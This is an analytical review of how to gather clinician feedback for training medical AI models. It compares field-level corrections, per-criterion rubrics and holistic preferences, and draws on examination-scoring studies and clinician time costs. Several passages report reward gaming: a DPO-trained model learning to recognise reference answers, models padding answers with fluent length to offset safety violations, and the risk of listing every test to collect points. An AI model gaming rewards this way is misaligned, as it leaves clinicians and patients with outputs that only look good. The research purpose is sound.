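Training on pairs that mixed the two styles barely improved the model's results on SLAKE and slightly worsened them on VQA-RAD. In a related test, a model trained with DPO on such pairs copied the length of the reference answers and ranked pairs more accurately as training went on, but its medical accuracy stalled. Its ranking accuracy rose because it had learned to recognise reference answers.

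Matching the styles fixed much of this on SLAKE, but edit pairs were not always the best way to match them. On VQA-RAD, edit pairs left the model just below its starting point, and pairs in the short reference style did clearly better. The researchers think this is because VQA-RAD's answers are short, so style has little room to mislead the model. Diagnostic fields are also short and often have a fixed vocabulary. For a value such as "right lower lobe", avoiding differences in style may bring little benefit, so corrections have to be justified by the information they provide about content.

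### How much the narrower reward adds

The main comparison in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* covers two models and averages results across SLAKE, VQA-RAD and a set of chest X-ray reports. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a general model with 4 billion parameters.

| Method | What earns the reward | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
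| No preference training | – | 61.21 | 63.24 |
| DPO | Whole answer | 64.46 | 62.73 |
| mDPO | Whole answer, with altered images | 64.82 | 63.87 |
| MMedPO | Whole answer, weighted by clinical importance, with altered images | 66.40 | 64.90 |
| Mask-DPO | Differing text only | 61.52 | 66.12 |
| RRPO | Differing text only, with a one-way regulariser | 68.15 | 65.26 |
| FIRE-MPO | Differing text only, with a two-way regulariser and damaged images | 69.71 | 67.41 |

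FIRE-MPO beat DPO by 5.3 points on one model and 4.7 on the other. Qwen was slightly worse after DPO than before preference training. DPO's scores on HuatuoGPT match those for edit pairs in the style test, so both methods apparently had the same pairs, and the gap on that model comes from how they used them.

Both the pairs and the loss contribute to the improvement. On SLAKE, the researchers trained HuatuoGPT with every combination of three kinds of pairs and three losses. DPO on pairs in the reference style scored 62.0. Switching to edit pairs raised the score to 64.3, and switching to FIRE-MPO's loss instead raised it to 63.8. Making both changes raised it to 68.1, more than the two separate gains combined. On this evidence, a medical project that collects field corrections but trains on them with ordinary DPO would get less than half of the improvement it could get with FIRE-MPO's loss.

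Training with the narrower reward is unstable without a regulariser. When the researchers removed the regulariser from FIRE-MPO, its GREEN score on X-ray reports fell from 80.70 to 58.42, far below the untrained model's 71.55. GREEN measures clinical agreement between reports rather than shared wording. Keeping the regulariser in just one direction prevented the collapse, with scores of 78.84 for KL(start, new) and 80.98 for KL(new, start).

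The collapse affected only the long reports, where many words receive no reward and, without a regulariser, nothing constrains how they change. On both question sets, the narrower reward still beat DPO without a regulariser, by about two points on SLAKE and three on VQA-RAD.

Mask-DPO's low score on HuatuoGPT probably duplicates the result for FIRE-MPO without the regulariser. Both have a report score of 58.42 and an average of 61.52, so they appear to come from one training run. On Qwen, Mask-DPO came second overall. The researchers say that fine-grained feedback can't be used without the regulariser, but the Qwen result contradicts this. It is fairer to conclude that training on a few words can fail badly on some models, and that developers should check long outputs before relying on it.

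The damaged images added little. Without them, HuatuoGPT's average fell from 69.72 to 69.34, and the report score rose by a point.

The researchers did not train DPO on edit pairs with FIRE-MPO's regulariser added, so some of the 3.8-point gap between the two losses on SLAKE may come from the regulariser rather than the narrower reward. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers to the questions it had helped to edit for training, and the tables give single scores without margins of error. A one-point gap between methods therefore means little, though a five-point gap on two different models is harder to dismiss.

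### One score or a score for each criterion

While FIRE-MPO locates errors within the text, ProMedical, by Geng and colleagues, separates an answer's qualities using criteria written for each question. For a question about sport and heart rhythm, one criterion is whether the answer identifies high-level endurance sport as a known risk factor. Criteria this specific are closer to diagnostic fields than a general label such as "accuracy".

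Models did most of the labelling. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each of about 50,000 questions. In each round, physicians reviewed 500 lists, corrected the faults, and added the corrected lists to the examples given to Gemini in the next round. Eventually 96.4% of the lists passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 then judged answers from three other models, and its marks agreed with experts' marks 93.2% of the time. Physicians labelled every case only in the test set of 795 cases.

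The physicians' reviews could change what the reward model learned to penalize. One user, whose aunt had liver cancer, had asked for advice "if you are a doctor". Under Gemini's criteria, a sympathetic and well-reasoned answer failed because it said it came from an AI. The physicians rewrote the rule so that the disclaimer counted as a safety feature and a professional tone counted separately. Correcting one such criterion can affect the marks on many answers, whereas a field correction fixes one output.

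The reward has three parts. S₁ is the weighted share of the main criteria that the answer meets, S₂ counts bonus qualities such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations:

r = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃.

The clip function keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β, so an answer that meets every main criterion can still gain from the bonus. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) If λ is at least 1 + β, an answer with a safety violation never scores above zero.

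This rule avoids a weakness of the simple veto, which gave outputs B and D both a reward of zero. Suppose λ is 1.2, wrong urgency is the only safety violation, and urgency counts three times as much as any other field. Output B, with only the urgency wrong, scores 0.63 − 1.2, or about −0.6. Output D, with every field wrong, scores −1.2. Both rank below any safe output, but B still earns a higher reward than D.

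The trained reward model picked the better answer in 86.55% of test cases, compared with 64.30% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Its lead over Qwen3-8B in judging answers matches the gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety that the abstract attributes to a different model, one trained to write answers. The answer-writing model scored 53.64 on HealthBench, compared with 46.27 for the same model trained with UltraMedical, an existing set of medical preferences.

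Three ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system and trained again, bear directly on the choice of format.

| What the researchers trained | One overall score | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, tested on ProMedical's cases | 83.15 | 88.50 |
| Answer-writing model, tested on ProMedical's cases | 73.15 | 76.39 |
| Reward model, tested on UltraMedical's pairs | 81.94 | 83.60 |

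Separate criteria scored higher in every comparison, by 1.7 to 5.4 points. The smallest gain is the most trustworthy, because it comes from another group's dataset and the researchers confirmed it with a second base model, Llama 3, on which separate criteria scored 83.14 against 81.86. The two larger gains rest on tables with inconsistent labels. For example, 88.50 is the reward model's overall accuracy in one table but its safety score in another, which lists its overall accuracy as 86.55. Other figures appear under both the reward model and the answer-writing model. It is plausible that separate criteria improve results, but the exact size of these gains is doubtful.

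The training algorithm mattered at least as much as the format. The answer-writing model learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each scores relative to the others. Training it with DPO on the same criteria gave a score of 72.05, which was lower than the result from GRPO with a single overall score.

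Geng and colleagues also found that a model trained on one blended score wrote longer, more fluent answers, which offset safety violations in the score. When they replaced the veto with an ordinary penalty, the model again wrote excessively long answers. DPO with reference answers led to the same exploitation of style. Separate criteria reduce it because fluency then does not affect the safety score.

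In all three ablations, a model marked each criterion, a formula combined the marks into "one overall score", and the single-score version received only that score. The experiments therefore measure what developers lose by discarding detail they already have. They don't test a clinician's own overall judgment, which could include considerations that nobody wrote down as a criterion.

### When the experts see no difference

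*Quark Medical Alignment* combines both kinds of feedback, partly because overall comparisons often produce no winner. The medical experts who compared pairs of answers for factual correctness saw no significant difference in up to 50% of pairs. Standard training discards these ties, which wastes the experts' expensive work.

The developers kept the ties and added a loss term for them, which raised the reward model's accuracy by 1 to 2%. The published term is −log σ(|d|), where d is the difference between the two answers' scores. As written, this term would push the scores of tied answers further apart instead of closer together, so the formula may contain a misprint.

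Quark's comparisons rank whole answers, but it also checks each claim to find which ones are at fault. A model trained partly on statements that human annotators extracted splits each answer into separate medical statements. Quark then retrieves evidence for each statement, and two automated judges decide whether the evidence supports it. Other rewards come from rubrics based on clinical guidelines.

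A diagnostic project could divide the work more efficiently by using field marks to rank many pairs of outputs and identify ties on correctness. Clinicians would then need to compare two outputs only when each is wrong somewhere the other is right, such as when one names the wrong lung and the other gives the wrong urgency.

### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have given clinicians equal time with field-level corrections and holistic preferences, trained diagnostic models on each set of responses, and compared the results. Combining the existing medical experiments can't provide this comparison, because none of them includes a true holistic arm. In each main comparison, the researchers derived the overall verdict from an edit or a list of marked criteria. This design isolates the value of knowing where an error is, but it leaves out how the clinician would weigh the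 errors for a particular patient.

The experiments also don't measure how much a model improves per hour of clinician time. Doctors made the edits in Yao and colleagues' data as part of their normal work, and the researchers used one set of edits for every method. The models that made the edits for FIRE-MPO were given the reference answer, so they didn't have to work out the right value. A clinician correcting a draft has to find the error first. If that takes ten times as long as choosing between two outputs, a gain of two to five points from the same number of pairs could disappear when clinician time is held equal.

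None of these projects trained a model to fill in a set of diagnostic fields such as urgency and next test. They tested X-ray reports, clinical notes and answers to questions. The experiments on FIRE-MPO and ProMedical used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which make more errors than the best current models, so an editor has more to correct.

A direct trial would randomly assign clinicians to correct fields, compare whole outputs, or split their time between the two, with everyone working on the same cases for the same number of hours. The developers would then train copies of the same starting model on each group's feedback, using the same regulariser throughout so that a gain from the regulariser would not be mistaken for a gain from the feedback. An independent panel would count the wrong fields in the trained models' outputs, weight them by harm, and separately choose which outputs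 it preferred without knowing how each model was trained.

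## What clinicians' overall judgments measure

The medical training experiments did not test what clinicians weigh when they choose between two outputs. Evidence on this comes from a platform where clinicians evaluate AI answers, and from medical examiners, who have scored students both item by item and overall for decades.

### One clinician's choice and ratings

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. They analysed data from MOOVE, a platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models. The 9,236 prompts ranged from short questions to full patient descriptions. The most direct test of this conclusion uses 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose an answer and scored both from −2 to +2.

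For each criterion, the researchers counted how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored lower or the same. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
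| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that on each criterion, the chosen answer scored no better than the alternative in 39 to 46% of cases. Almost all of those cases were ties. When the scores differed, clinicians had chosen the more accurate answer 97% of the time and the less harmful one 93% of the time.

A clinician may have considered safety even when two answers tie on it. If they are equally safe, she has to choose on other grounds. The scale is also coarse, so one of two answers that both score +1 may still be slightly safer. In the 19.8% of comparisons where the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion, the clinician must have chosen it for another reason or for a safety difference too small for the scale to show.

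However, the close match between choices and scores may be partly artificial. A clinician who has just clicked "A is better" may score A higher to stay consistent, or may choose A because she has just given it higher scores. Scores from a separate panel would probably contradict her choices more than 2 to 4% of the time.

Even 4% would matter in training, because about 200 of these comparisons would reward the more harmful answer. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a choice whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley-Terry model. That rule would reverse at most about 6% of the choices in these comparisons. It needs the separate scores, so a project that collects only clicks can't use it.

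### What else goes into a choice

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each choice from the differences between the two answers. They fitted separate models to three groups of features, then one to all of them. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of guessing),

which is 0 for a model no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. With two options, an R² can be converted into the typical probability that the model gave to the clinician's actual choice, 0.5^(1 − R²).

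| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer, or escalating the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper calls length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal" and concludes that it explains slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. But the two main groups of features overlap heavily. All the features together reach an R² of 0.731. Adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features raises R² by 0.143, and adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could belong to either group.

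Completeness may not belong in the surface group either. An answer about the 67-year-old man that never mentions his low oxygen is dangerous because it is incomplete. The paper's introduction lists omitted red flags among the errors that can harm patients. The two groups differ by only 0.037, so moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse their order. Length is the only feature in the surface group that clinicians didn't rate themselves, and the paper gives no separate R² for it.

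When clinicians compared two answers to the same prompt, they chose the one they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time. The chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones, in 50% of ratings compared with 24%. But those failure rates pool answers to different prompts, and difficult cases probably get longer answers, so the two results together don't show that clinicians reward long, wrong answers.

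### Rankings of models that saw different cases

The paper's other main argument compares whole models. It mainly contrasts the model clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with a "more conservative" model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks second in preference. GPT-OSS-120B had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their Bradley-Terry scores of 0.82 and 0.73 imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS-120B over Gemini 2.5 Flash only 52% of the time. The contrast therefore suggests that two almost equally popular models can differ greatly in safety, but not that clinicians reject conservative models.

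Even that interpretation assumes that the two models faced similar cases, and Elhassan and colleagues warn that cases differed between models. The five models that also answered questions about images failed on accuracy in 26 to 42% of ratings, compared with 0 to 18% for the other seven. For heart tracings, the accuracy failure rate was 87%. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on whether clinicians gave it tracings to read.

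The reported correlation between preference and failure is also hard to interpret. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.64 for 12 models. If this was calculated from preference scores, where higher means more popular, popular models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's argument. If it was calculated from rank numbers, where 1 is the most popular, the result supports the argument. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives a value close to zero under either convention. The text also states that some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the table contains only one negative average, −0.09 on accuracy, for the model ranked ninth.

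The recommendation to report failure rates separately is better supported than the ranking analysis. On heart tracings, 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. If the two answers in a pair failed independently, both would fail about 81% of the time. The clinician would still have to pick a winner in those pairs, and only the separate scores would show that neither answer is fit to use.

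### Checklists and global ratings in examinations

The strongest evidence for holistic judgment comes from medical education. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through timed stations, each with a task such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. An examiner can tick off the student's actions on a checklist, which resembles marking fields right or wrong, or give a global rating of the whole performance. Educators adopted checklists to make marking more objective, but some now argue that global ratings serve that purpose better.

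An emergency-care examination in the Netherlands supports that view. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) studied 144 trainee doctors, who each treated one simulated patient. Raters marked whether each of 8 to 11 critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, was correct and whether it was timely. They also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. Eight instructors then independently scored videos of 22 of the trainees.

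Dankbaar and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between candidates rather than from differences between raters or from chance. The ICC was 0.50 for the overall mark, 0.39 for timeliness and 0.30 for correctness. To reach a reliability of 0.80, an examination would need 4 raters using the overall mark, 5 using the timeliness checklist or 13 using the correctness checklist.

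The overall mark also correlated more strongly with a separate knowledge test (0.27) than the checklist did (0.14). This gap is weaker evidence than the difference in agreement, because chance would produce one as large about a fifth of the time in a group of this size.

The raters, who included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, said afterwards that they had disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Dankbaar and colleagues attribute this to the raters' different backgrounds. Doctors who write checklists also often disagree about what to include and how much weight each item deserves, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*.

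But the emergency checklist was also at a disadvantage because the videos came from two scenarios in which trainees had averaged 92% and 96% on it in the live examination. When scores are that high, trainees barely differ, and even a few stray marks can lower the ICC sharply. Another scenario, with an average of only 40%, would have left more room for real differences between trainees.

A study of heart ultrasound found the opposite. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had 45 doctors at three levels of experience scan the same healthy man. An expert gave each set of images a global rating from 1 to 5, then scored every image on a checklist worth up to 440 points in total. A second expert rescored ten of the scans. Agreement between the two experts (ICC) was 0.95 for the checklist total and 0.61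 for the global rating.

The checklist lost much of its lead over the global rating when Nielsen and colleagues used the average score instead of the total, which lowered the checklist's ICC to 0.66. Dividing every total by the same number wouldn't change the ICC, so the average presumably left out images that a doctor had failed to record. Two experts can easily agree that an image is missing. When they judged the quality of the images that were there, they agreed with each other only slightly more using the checklist than using the global rating.

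Two further studies show how much the results vary. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) asked six experienced and six new raters to score 12 students on tasks such as suturing skin and putting a halter on a cow. *Ready to run the wards?* compared the formats on four tasks for future doctors. The studies use different statistics, so the figures can be compared only within each row.

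| Examination | Measure of reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care (Dankbaar and colleagues) | ICC | 0.30 correct, 0.39 timely | 0.50 |
| Heart ultrasound (Nielsen and colleagues) | ICC | 0.95 total, 0.66 average | 0.61 |
| Veterinary tasks, experienced raters (Read and colleagues) | Consistency across raters and stations | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Veterinary tasks, new raters (Read and colleagues) | Consistency across raters and stations | 0.42 | 0.70 |
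| History taking (*Ready to run the wards?*) | Rank correlation between raters | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination (*Ready to run the wards?*) | Rank correlation between raters | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Case presentation (*Ready to run the wards?*) | Rank correlation between raters | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inserting a drip (*Ready to run the wards?*) | Rank correlation between raters | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Global ratings did better in the veterinary study, but raters always filled in the checklist first, so they had gone through the details before judging the whole. The "global" scale also had six to eight dimensions, which makes it more like a rubric than a single overall judgment. *The risks of thoroughness* avoided both problems by scoring 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with just one global rating per station. Read and colleagues report that the global ratings in that study were at least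 as reliable as the checklists.

In *Ready to run the wards?*, reliability depended more on the task than on the format. The two formats never differed by more than 0.13, but reliability on the checklist ranged from 0.34 for taking a history to 0.83 for inserting a drip. Raters agree easily on concrete, visible steps. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports an extreme case, an ICC of 0.99 among raters using 22 such steps.

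The debate over checklists and global ratings was still open in 2015, when Sherbino discussed a systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues of simulation-based assessments that used both (*#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*). Later studies found that the two often rank students similarly. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.86 across 71 students, though the same examiner gave both scores, which probably raised the figure. In Khan and Khan's *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), checklist scores accounted for 35% to 87% of the variation in global ratings, depending on the station. Where the two diverge, they suggest basing pass/fail decisions mainly on checklists and using global ratings to help with borderline students.

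### Experts who skip steps

Scores can be reliable without measuring expertise. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues found, by Mahmoud's account, that experienced doctors scored lower than residents and students on an examination's checklists but higher on its global ratings. The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer questions because they know which answers would change their decision, and they lose checklist points for every question they skip.

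Checklists don't measure experience less well than global ratings on every task. In the heart ultrasound study, the checklist total correlated with the doctors' experience almost as strongly as the global rating did (0.74 and 0.76). A good scan needs the full set of recommended images, so skipping steps doesn't indicate skill.

Students also adapt to the form used to score them. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions, scored better on the checklist and did worse on the global rating. Students who expected a global rating asked more open questions and had the opposite results. A language model trained on a reward adapts far more thoroughly than a student preparing for an exam, and if it is rewarded for every relevant test it mentions, it can learn to mention every test it knows.

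This tactic works less well on diagnostic fields than on checklists, because the fields record conclusions rather than steps. A "next test" field has room for one answer, and experts and beginners alike have to fill in the urgency field. Hodges and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to rubrics that count points in a long free-text answer.

Other differences limit what we can learn from the examinations about training a model. Examiners give each candidate a separate global rating, so the ratings don't test the choice between two outputs that most preference training uses. Examiners may also miss an action while watching a performance, whereas a written output can be reread.

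An examination also has a different purpose from a reward model. It ranks candidates by combining their scores from several stations, and it needs several because performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next. Dankbaar and colleagues note that scores on different cases rarely correlate by more than 0.1 to 0.3. A reward model has to score each output separately, and a format that ranks candidates reliably over many cases may still score single outputs badly.

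### Agreement on AI-written conclusions

In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report, for each of 200 CT scans of cancer patients. One was by the original radiologist, one was from a custom model trained on the radiologists' past reports, and one was from GPT-4.1, a general model. Clinicians rated the impressions on several criteria and then chose a favourite, without knowing who or what had written each one.

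In two groups of three clinicians, two members rated each of 40 cases. Phadke and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the clinicians judged | Independent radiologists | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite impression | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Correctness | 0.03 | – |
| Completeness | 0.30 | – |
| Conciseness | 0.67 | – |
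| Clarity | – | 0.05 |
| Clinical usefulness | – | −0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Extent of harm | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Neither format was clearly better. Oncologists agreed more about their favourite impression than about any single criterion, while radiologists agreed about their favourite hardly more than expected by chance. Most of these estimates are very uncertain because there were only 40 shared cases. The 95% interval for agreement on the favourite impression runs from −0.17 to 0.23 for radiologists and from 0.05 to 0.50 for oncologists.

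Radiologists gave all three kinds of impression an average of at least 2.80 out of 3 for correctness, so there were few errors to agree about. The low agreement on correctness therefore doesn't mean that they constantly disagreed about facts. The same ceiling affected the emergency-care checklist. Agreement was highest on conciseness, where the impressions also differed most, averaging 1.36 for GPT-4.1 and at least 2.72 for the others. In MOOVE, agreement was also lower on accuracy than on safety, and it was highest on broader qualities such as fairness and confidence. Agreement on accuracy was weak in both cases, even though accuracy sounds like the most objective criterion.

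Preferences also depended heavily on who was judging. The reported gaps between the three options imply that the original radiologists chose GPT-4.1's impression in about 4% of cases, independent radiologists in 14% and oncologists in 34%. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the original radiologists and 34 for the custom model. Radiologists strongly preferred the shorter impressions, so not all clinicians share the preference for longer answers seen on MOOVE. A reward model trained on radiologists' clicks would favor what radiologists prefer, even if oncologists act on the report.

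About a fifth of the ratings came with a comment on the choice. Half of those comments concerned the level of detail, and another quarter concerned clarity, specificity or the order of priorities. The impressions differed little in correctness, so clinicians chose between them on these other qualities, as they probably did in MOOVE's ties. Rad AI, which makes the custom model, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. This is a reason for caution about that model's results, but it matters less for the findings on how far clinicians agreed.

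### Comparing answers or scoring them

In *PulseMind*, a paper on developing a model for medical consultations, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the claim that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. They had a GPT model judge answers on accuracy, usefulness, language quality and whether the answer asked for missing information. The judge used both absolute scoring, giving each answer a mark out of 5, and relative scoring, deciding whether one answer was better than, worse than or equal to another.

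Fifty medical experts then checked a random tenth of the judgments. They agreed with 86.1% of the relative verdicts and 51.5% of the absolute scores. Some of that gap arises because the relative verdicts had three options and the absolute scores had five. If all options were equally common, random choices would match the experts' about a third of the time for relative verdicts and a fifth of the time for absolute scores. Correcting for chance on that assumption gives agreement of 0.79 and 0.39, which is still a large difference.

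However, the experts were checking GPT's verdicts and may have gone along with a plausible one instead of forming their own view. An expert may also reject a score of 4 because she would have given a 5, even though she and GPT would rank the answers in the same order. The experiment shows that GPT's comparisons were more acceptable to experts than its scores, but it doesn't measure how consistently experts themselves compare or score.

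The judge compared the answers separately on each dimension, so these comparisons weren't holistic preferences either. The result supports comparing answers over scoring them, but provides no evidence that judging a whole answer is better than judging its parts.

Xu and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to train their model. The judge compared each new answer with answers from five other models on the four dimensions, and the reward was the share of these 20 comparisons that the new answer won. On the researchers' own consultation benchmark, the model won 65.2% of comparisons against rival models before this training and 76.0% after it. Training with absolute scores instead lowered the win rate to 54.7%.

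On that benchmark, GPT-4 compared answers on the same four dimensions, so the test closely resembled the reward. On independent medical question sets, models trained on comparisons did only 0.2 to 2.7 points better than models trained on scores.

Absolute scores failed partly because they barely separated good models. Seven models averaged between 4.01 and 4.35 out of 5. Marking a diagnostic field right or wrong avoids much of this problem, because the clinician doesn't have to decide whether "left lower lobe" deserves a 3 or a 4 when the pneumonia is on the right.

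## What each format costs in clinicians' time

Developers pay for clinicians' hours, so a format's value depends on how much usable feedback clinicians produce per hour. Much of the work in either format is reading, so the measured times only partly support the expectation that checking six fields takes longer than clicking "A is better".

### Measured times

The crowd workers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer. They took about as long to give six preferences among four answers, or one minute per preference. Marking took four times as long per answer, partly because workers also had to cite the passage that contradicted each false statement and rewrite the answer.

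But the six preferences overlap. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C, so without ties the six clicks only select one of 24 possible rankings, which is at most 4.6 bits of information. The researchers discarded the roughly 12% of pairs that were ties, leaving about five usable preferences per question, compared with labels on about five sentence parts and two sentences, plus a corrected answer. Writing an answer from scratch was much slower, taking about 15 minutes by the original question set creators' estimate.

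The medical timings come from separate studies of different tasks. In *Actionable Feedback*, nurse practitioners judged single edits to summaries of hospital stays and, in another task, compared two whole summaries to see which was better supported by the patient's record. Physician trainees in *MedPAIR* (2025) answered medical questions and labelled how relevant each sentence of the case was. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 rubrics for judging AI-written documentation. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) timed nine ophthalmologists answering patients' questions about cataract surgery, with and without a draft from GPT-4o.

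| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Mark and correct one answer (Wu and colleagues) | 6 min |
| Give six preferences among four answers (Wu and colleagues) | 6 min |
| Judge one edit to a hospital summary (*Actionable Feedback*) | 18 min |
| Compare two hospital summaries (*Actionable Feedback*) | 20 min |
| Answer a question and label every sentence (*MedPAIR*) | 3.3 min |
| Produce a rubric for one case (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | 17.7 min |
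| Read a draft reply and edit it if necessary (Sharma and colleagues) | 28 s |
| Write a reply from scratch (Sharma and colleagues) | 52 s |

The nurse practitioners' times are total hours divided by the number of judgments. The nurse practitioners took almost as long to judge one small edit as to compare two complete summaries, probably because they had to read long documents first in both tasks. They answered different questions in the two tasks, so the two-minute difference is only weak evidence about the formats themselves.

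Examiners' global ratings should also save time. Nielsen and colleagues expected them to be quicker than a checklist but timed neither. Their checklist required up to 88 ratings per heart scan, compared with one global rating. However, at the levels of agreement they found, an examination would need three raters using the global rating to reach the usual reliability target of 0.80, while one rater using the checklist exceeded it. At that target, the global rating saves time only if each rater spends less than a third as long on it as on the checklist, including the time to look through the images.

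### The equal-cost assumption

In a follow-up by Collins and colleagues, people compared pairs of images. An overall choice took 52.7 seconds on average, while choices on single attributes took between 12.8 seconds (funny) and 56.1 seconds (distorted). All eight attributes together took 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as the overall choice. But when Collins and colleagues compared the effort needed to train reward models for images, they assumed that every label takes the same effort, which would make labelling eight attributes eight times as much work as one overall judgment.

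Labeling the three attributes behind the artificial rule in the controlled experiment took 60 seconds in total, hardly more than making one overall choice. Detailed feedback can therefore take much less time than the equal-time assumption implies, if developers know which attributes matter. In the main experiment, however, the detailed model would still have done worse with faster labeling, because it did worse even with the same number of images.

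The timings probably don't show how long a well-designed form would take, either. People answered each attribute question in a separate task, so they had to look at the images again each time. Some of the quick answers, such as those about humour, were also nearly worthless. Questions about distortion took the longest, perhaps because people had to inspect the images closely. Diagnostic fields would also take different amounts of time. A clinician can judge urgency from the oxygen level in front of her, but she has to open the X-ray to check which lung is affected.

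### A cost model

Let C be the time to read the case, R the time to read one output, q the time to check one field, n the number of fields and h the time to make an overall choice. Then

time to check one output = C + R + nq

time to compare two outputs = C + 2R + h.

As an illustration, suppose a clinician needs 4 minutes to read the case, 1 minute to read each output, 15 seconds to check each of an output's six fields, and 30 seconds to choose between two outputs. Checking one output then takes 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 minutes, and comparing two takes 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 minutes. At the $100 an hour assumed in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a thousand judgments in either format would cost about $10,800.

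Thirty seconds is a reasonable allowance for a clinician to choose carefully between two outputs, because the clinician only has to check the fields that differ. If each output gets 10% of its fields wrong independently, the two differ on about one field in six. Checking that field takes 15 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds to weigh the difference.

Both formulas include the time for the case, so a longer case doesn't change which format is quicker, but it does make the difference between them less important. The other changes affect the formats differently.

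| Change to the example | Check every field of one output | Compare two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 min | 6.5 min |
| Ten fields, with a proportionally longer output | 8.2 min | 7.8 min |
| The case takes 20 minutes to read | 22.5 min | 22.5 min |
| One field takes 3 minutes to look up | 9.3 min | 7.0 min |
| Four outputs for the same case | 14 min for 24 marks | 11 min for 6 preferences |

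An extra field adds 25 seconds to the field-level task, 10 for reading and 15 for checking. It adds 20 seconds to the comparison, because the clinician reads the field twice. Extra fields therefore slow the comparison slightly less than the field-level task.

The formats differ more in the time they take when a field has to be looked up. Suppose the clinician has to find an old scan to check the location, which takes three minutes. With field ratings, she has to do this for every output. In a comparison, she can skip it when both outputs name the same lung, which happens about 81% of the time at a 10% error rate. This saves time, but she misses the error if both outputs name the wrong lung. She may also skip the search when the outputs differ, but then the comparison is quick because her choice ignores the location.

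Reading the case once for several outputs saves time in both formats. With four outputs, the time per preference falls from 6.5 minutes to 1.8, and the time to check an output falls from 6.5 minutes to 3.5. This may explain much of why preferences seemed fast in the experiment on factual questions, where workers read the passages once and then compared four answers.

### Information per minute

Dividing the bit counts from the theory of feedback by these times gives a rough estimate of how much information each format yields per minute. The table assumes that supplying the right value adds 30 seconds per wrong field. The last column shows how long marking six fields would have to take to yield only as much information per minute as a 6.5-minute comparison worth a full bit.

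| Share of fields wrong | Right/wrong marks, bits per minute | Marks plus right values, bits per minute | Comparison, bits per minute at most | Break-even time for marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 18 min |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 11 min |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5.5 min |

If a model gets 10% of its fields wrong, marking the errors could take a clinician nearly three times as long as comparing outputs and still give as much information per minute. At 2%, marks alone give less information than a comparison, but marks with the correct values give slightly more.

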